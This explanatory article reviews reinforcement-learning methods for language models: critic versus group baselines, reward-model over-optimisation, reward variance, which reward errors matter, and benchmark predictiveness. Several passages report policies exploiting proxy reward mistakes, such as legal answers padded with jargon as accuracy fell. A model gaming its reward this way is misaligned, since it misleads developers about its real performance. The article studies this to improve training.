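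The explanation fits the Python runs better than the others. On single responses, LiSAO fell behind only after step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic adds little in this setting because a group average is already a good baseline for one response. Their final comparison is also close, with a lead of 1.4 points, or about one more problem solved out of 90. The two methods also differed in clipping, since GRPO used the ordinary kind and LiSAO used SAO's rule.

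LiSAO trained faster than GRPO, even though it also had to train a critic. On eight GPUs, LiSAO took 35.5 hours for 500 steps with Python, while GRPO took 39.6 hours with its faster division of the hardware. On single responses, the times were 31.8 and 36.4 hours.

### Switching from the group to the critic

Bai and colleagues' own method, Li2SAO, begins with groups of eight and changes over when the critic is ready:

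1. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group average.
2. An extra loss pushes the critic to score successful responses at least 0.1 above failed ones.
3. After at least 60 steps, the trainer checks whether the critic explains more than 20% of the variance within groups and ranks more than 65% of mixed pairs correctly.
4. Once both have held for ten steps in a row, or after 150 steps at the latest, training switches permanently to one response per prompt and SAO's advantages.

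Subtracting the group average stops the critic from doing well merely by recognising hard problems. If $p$ is the policy's chance of solving the problem and $K$ is the group size, the critic's average target at state $s$ is

$$
\mathbb{E}[R_i - \bar R \mid s] = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(V(s) - p\right)
$$

before the trainer discards groups in which every response got the same reward. At the prompt this is zero for every problem, however hard. After the switch, the critic has to predict the full reward, so it must relearn each problem's difficulty. With λ close to 1, this error mostly adds noise, and accuracy on the training problems held up through the change.

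Li2SAO finished ahead of both alternatives:

| Method | Single response | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

The switch may not be why Li2SAO beat GRPO. On single responses, Li2SAO was already 7.4 points ahead at step 100, and it didn't switch until step 142. Until then, its policy used the same advantages and group size as GRPO. The main difference was SAO's clipping rule, which had also greatly improved GRPO in Hou and colleagues' runs. Comparing Li2SAO with LiSAO is fairer because both use that rule, and the result supports starting with a group when no trained critic is available.

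Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models on software problems for 200 steps and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified. GSPO is a group method that gives the whole attempt one advantage, as GRPO does, but clips the whole response at once:

| Method | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| GRPO | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| GSPO | 25.8% | 53.6% |
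| LiSAO | 25.4% | 53.2% |
| Li2SAO | 27.2% | 54.2% |

Li2SAO solved seven more problems than GSPO on one model and three more on the other, while GSPO solved two more than LiSAO on each. So even on attempts of up to 300 turns, one score for the whole task worked about as well as token-level credit from a critic that started untrained.

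## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

Developers usually choose the reward model that ranks responses most accurately, expecting it to train the best policy, but experiments only partly support this. An accurate reward model lets training run further before the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. However, accuracy is a poor predictor of how fast the policy improves, or of which of several decent reward models will suit a particular policy.

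### Over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes many new judgements throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

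The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)
$$

With PPO, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to $d = 4.5$. In the PPO runs, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, so larger proxies did better because they had a lower $\beta$. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

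More training data also helped, although proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out pairs were equally hard to exploit, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. This supports choosing reward models by accuracy, but the proxies shared an architecture and a labeller, so they differed in fewer ways than public reward models do.

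A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. Like stopping early, adding a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score keeps rising, by half as much as the proxy. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as training moves the policy towards unusual responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The paper's remedy is to give the reward model the policy's internal states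 as input, so that it can adapt as they change.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO. Rubric rewards can produce the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate test around step 240, then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%.

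The gold score doesn't always rise first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions:

| Step | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a small distance from the original policy does not guarantee safety.

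As a policy is optimised more strongly against a proxy reward, its true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scores every response too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks responses correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is therefore too general when it argues that stronger optimisation systematically pushes a policy towards whatever its evaluator fails to measure.

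### Accurate scores that are too close together

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which policy-gradient training uses. Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and two invented reward models both rank them correctly:

| | Best answer | Second | Third | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| Narrow model | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.00085 |

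Both models' rewards average 0.5, so the best answer has an advantage of +0.4 under the wide model and +0.04 under the narrow one. Every gap between rewards is ten times smaller under the narrow model, so the gradient is too. With the same small learning rate and no KL penalty, training on the narrow model takes ten times as long. A KL penalty of fixed strength would also outweigh the narrow model's reward sooner.

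Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$
\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}
$$

This lower limit is 4.6 times as high for the narrow model as for the wide one. It applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest. A further theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, because a model may give clearly different scores to the answers one policy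 tends to write but similar scores to those of another. The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparisons between reward models also assume that the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately.

Either a higher learning rate or GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would remove the difference in this example. The division gives the best answer an advantage of +1.37 under both reward models. Reward variance therefore matters most when the trainer doesn't rescale rewards separately for each prompt.

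To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a narrow version of the gold model that kept its rankings. All the reward models had the same overall scale. The table leaves out two of the mixtures:

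| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The narrow gold model, which was built to have perfect accuracy and low reward variance, raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold score more than training on the gold model itself. After one pass, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough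 because they come from very few reward models, including the purpose-built narrow one.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the proxies, the gold score levelled off sooner and could then fall. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score with less drift from the original policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, which one worked best depended on the policy. The least accurate had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but this did not lead to a higher gold score.

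### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

An overlapping group of researchers asked which scoring mistakes matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
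| An answer gets the wrong score, but one still below the policy's average | usually benign: the answer becomes less likely anyway |
| A very unlikely answer gets the wrong score | benign: it hardly affects the update |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | beneficial: the policy moves towards better answers sooner |

The last case follows from how policy gradients work. In the simplest setting, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number, or logit, which grows at the rate

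$$
\pi(y)\left(r(y) - V\right)
$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $V$ is the policy's average reward. In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 0.5, and three bad answers with a reward of −1 share the rest. The average reward is 0, so the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.40. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, and the best one becomes even rarer. Once nearly every response is the mediocre answer, the gradient almost vanishes.

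If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best answer's logit now rises at a rate of 0.095 and the mediocre answer's falls at 0.05, so the policy moves straight towards the best answer.

Reward variance is higher with the correct scores (0.82) than with the mistaken one (0.19), yet the policy trains faster with the mistaken score. Choosing the reward with the higher variance would therefore slow training here. With the correct scores, the variance collapses later, when the policy gets stuck.

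Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If its initial probability is $p$, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct scores and at most on the order of $1/p$ with the mistaken score. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as $p$ shrinks, and is only about 3, before constant factors, when $p$ is one in a million. The proof also assumes that the answers are unrelated. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help the policy find the best one.

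The proof that errors on unlikely answers are benign covers only a fixed amount of training, and the initial probability it requires shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Over a long run, a rare response that scores very highly can still come to dominate the policy's output.

### A revised measure of accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this classification to define harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. Suppose a reward model scores the policy's responses 0.6 on average, a preferred response 0.3 and a rejected one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would tend to make the rejected response less likely. However, harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, because the preferred response may have been an excellent one that the policy should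 learn.

They trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold standard, and measured accuracy on prompts from the training set. The gains below come from the paper's results for single reward models:

| Policy | Largest gain in gold score | Gain with the most accurate reward model | Gain with the highest harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.374 | 0.278 | 0.374 |
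| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.257 | 2.187 | 2.187 |

Choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy gave the best one for both Llama policies, but it made no difference for Qwen and did slightly worse for OLMo. Across all 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gain than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

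Neither measure clearly predicted the worst failure. A 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM reward model was the best choice for OLMo, but training Llama-3.2-1B with it lowered the gold score by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original model's less than 1% of the time. Yet the InternLM model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, higher than that of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model.

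### When partial credit slows learning

A verifier that gives partial credit can also leave a policy stuck on mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues added two checkable instructions to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both.

When the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the other half. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards usually worked.

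Other pairs showed the opposite problem. The all-or-nothing reward failed on two unequal instructions because the policy almost never followed both at the start, but the policy learned them quickly with partial credit. The paper cites research in which training began with partial credit and later switched to rewarding only full correctness, so it didn't depend on successes the policy couldn't yet produce. Rubrics that add up points for separate criteria carry the same risk when some criteria are much easier than others.

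### RewardBench 2 and trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its usefulness. The benchmark mostly measures how often a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four. For best-of-n sampling, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained by imitation, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and used each of 113 reward models to select one response per prompt. The average score of the selected responses correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

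They deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models gave mostly correct answers to these questions, leaving few wrong answers for the reward models to tell from right ones. The correlation may therefore be lower for a policy that already does well on its tasks.

They also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The Tulu-based reward models in the table started from versions of Tulu 3 8B, and "matching prompts" means that their training data included the prompts used in PPO:

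| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, low-scoring | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very poor reward model gave a poor policy, but above a benchmark score of about 50, higher accuracy made no visible difference. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is slightly negative. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

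The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among samples, but they barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training alone was enough of a mismatch. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL penalty. Reward models' mild bias toward text from their own base model's family may have contributed, but the researchers didn't test this.

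They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, but starting from a model of the policy's own lineage. The Princeton experiments suggest that matching the lineage is not always best. A Llama-based reward model produced the largest gain for the Qwen policy, ahead of four reward models built on Qwen3, and the best reward model for the OLMo policy came from the InternLM family. These runs were short and measured progress with a gold reward model instead of benchmark tasks, so a family mismatch may do more harm in other settings.

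### Why the correlations disagree

When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on training prompts, it correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. This does not contradict the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things.

Best-of-n sampling only requires the reward model to rank existing responses correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however close together its scores are. Policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between scores, and it changes the responses that the reward model scores.

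The 2026 study also computed its own benchmark scores, leaving out the Ties questions and replacing the benchmark's labels with ArmoRM's preferences, so its "accuracy" meant agreement with ArmoRM. It compared a narrower range of reward models, too. On the training prompts, all 13 agreed with ArmoRM on 78% to 86% of pairs, whereas Malik and colleagues included models they had trained on reversed labels to make them bad. Without those models, Malik and colleagues' PPO results also show no benefit from a higher score.

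How reward models compare also depends on the gold standard used to measure improvement. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model has an official RewardBench 2 score of 84.1, and a small Gemma reward model scores 30.6. Yet with ArmoRM as the gold standard, Llama-3.2-3B improved by 0.33 when trained with the Gemma model and by 0.24 when trained with the Skywork model. A GPT-4 judge also preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones more often after training with the Gemma model (77%) than with the Skywork model (68%). But when Skywork's model was the gold standard for Llama-3.2-1B, the policy gained 0.33 with the Gemma model and 0.50 to 0.53 with smaller Skywork models. That test favours the smaller Skywork models, which come from the same developers and dataset as the gold standard.

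A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict training results better. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark of individual users' preferences correlated more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than earlier personalised benchmarks did. They judged the trained policies by the same kind of personal criteria that their benchmark uses, so the result is stronger evidence for matching the benchmark to the task than for any particular benchmark.

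### Testing on the policy's latest responses

Checking a reward model on the policy's latest responses seems a natural answer to these problems, but the result can be misleading. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied systems in which a separate model checks one part of a task. In one example, a response to a maths problem succeeds if its answer is correct and in a box, and the checker judges only the box. Suppose that a developer measures how often the checker scores a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. If $q$ is the share of failures that do have a box, a perfect checker gets

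$$
(1-q) \times 1 + q \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}
$$

Before training, 16% of failures had a box, so a checker that detected boxes perfectly would score 0.92. After training, the policy nearly always used a box. The share of failures with a box, $q$, was 0.96, and the same checker would score 0.52. The real checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though it could still detect a missing box almost perfectly. Over the same training, the policy's success rate doubled.

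A developer who saw only the falling score might retrain the checker on the latest responses, which contain hardly any missing boxes to learn from. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments with electrocardiogram data, this kind of retraining made a checker perform worse, and keeping examples of the old failures in the data prevented the decline.
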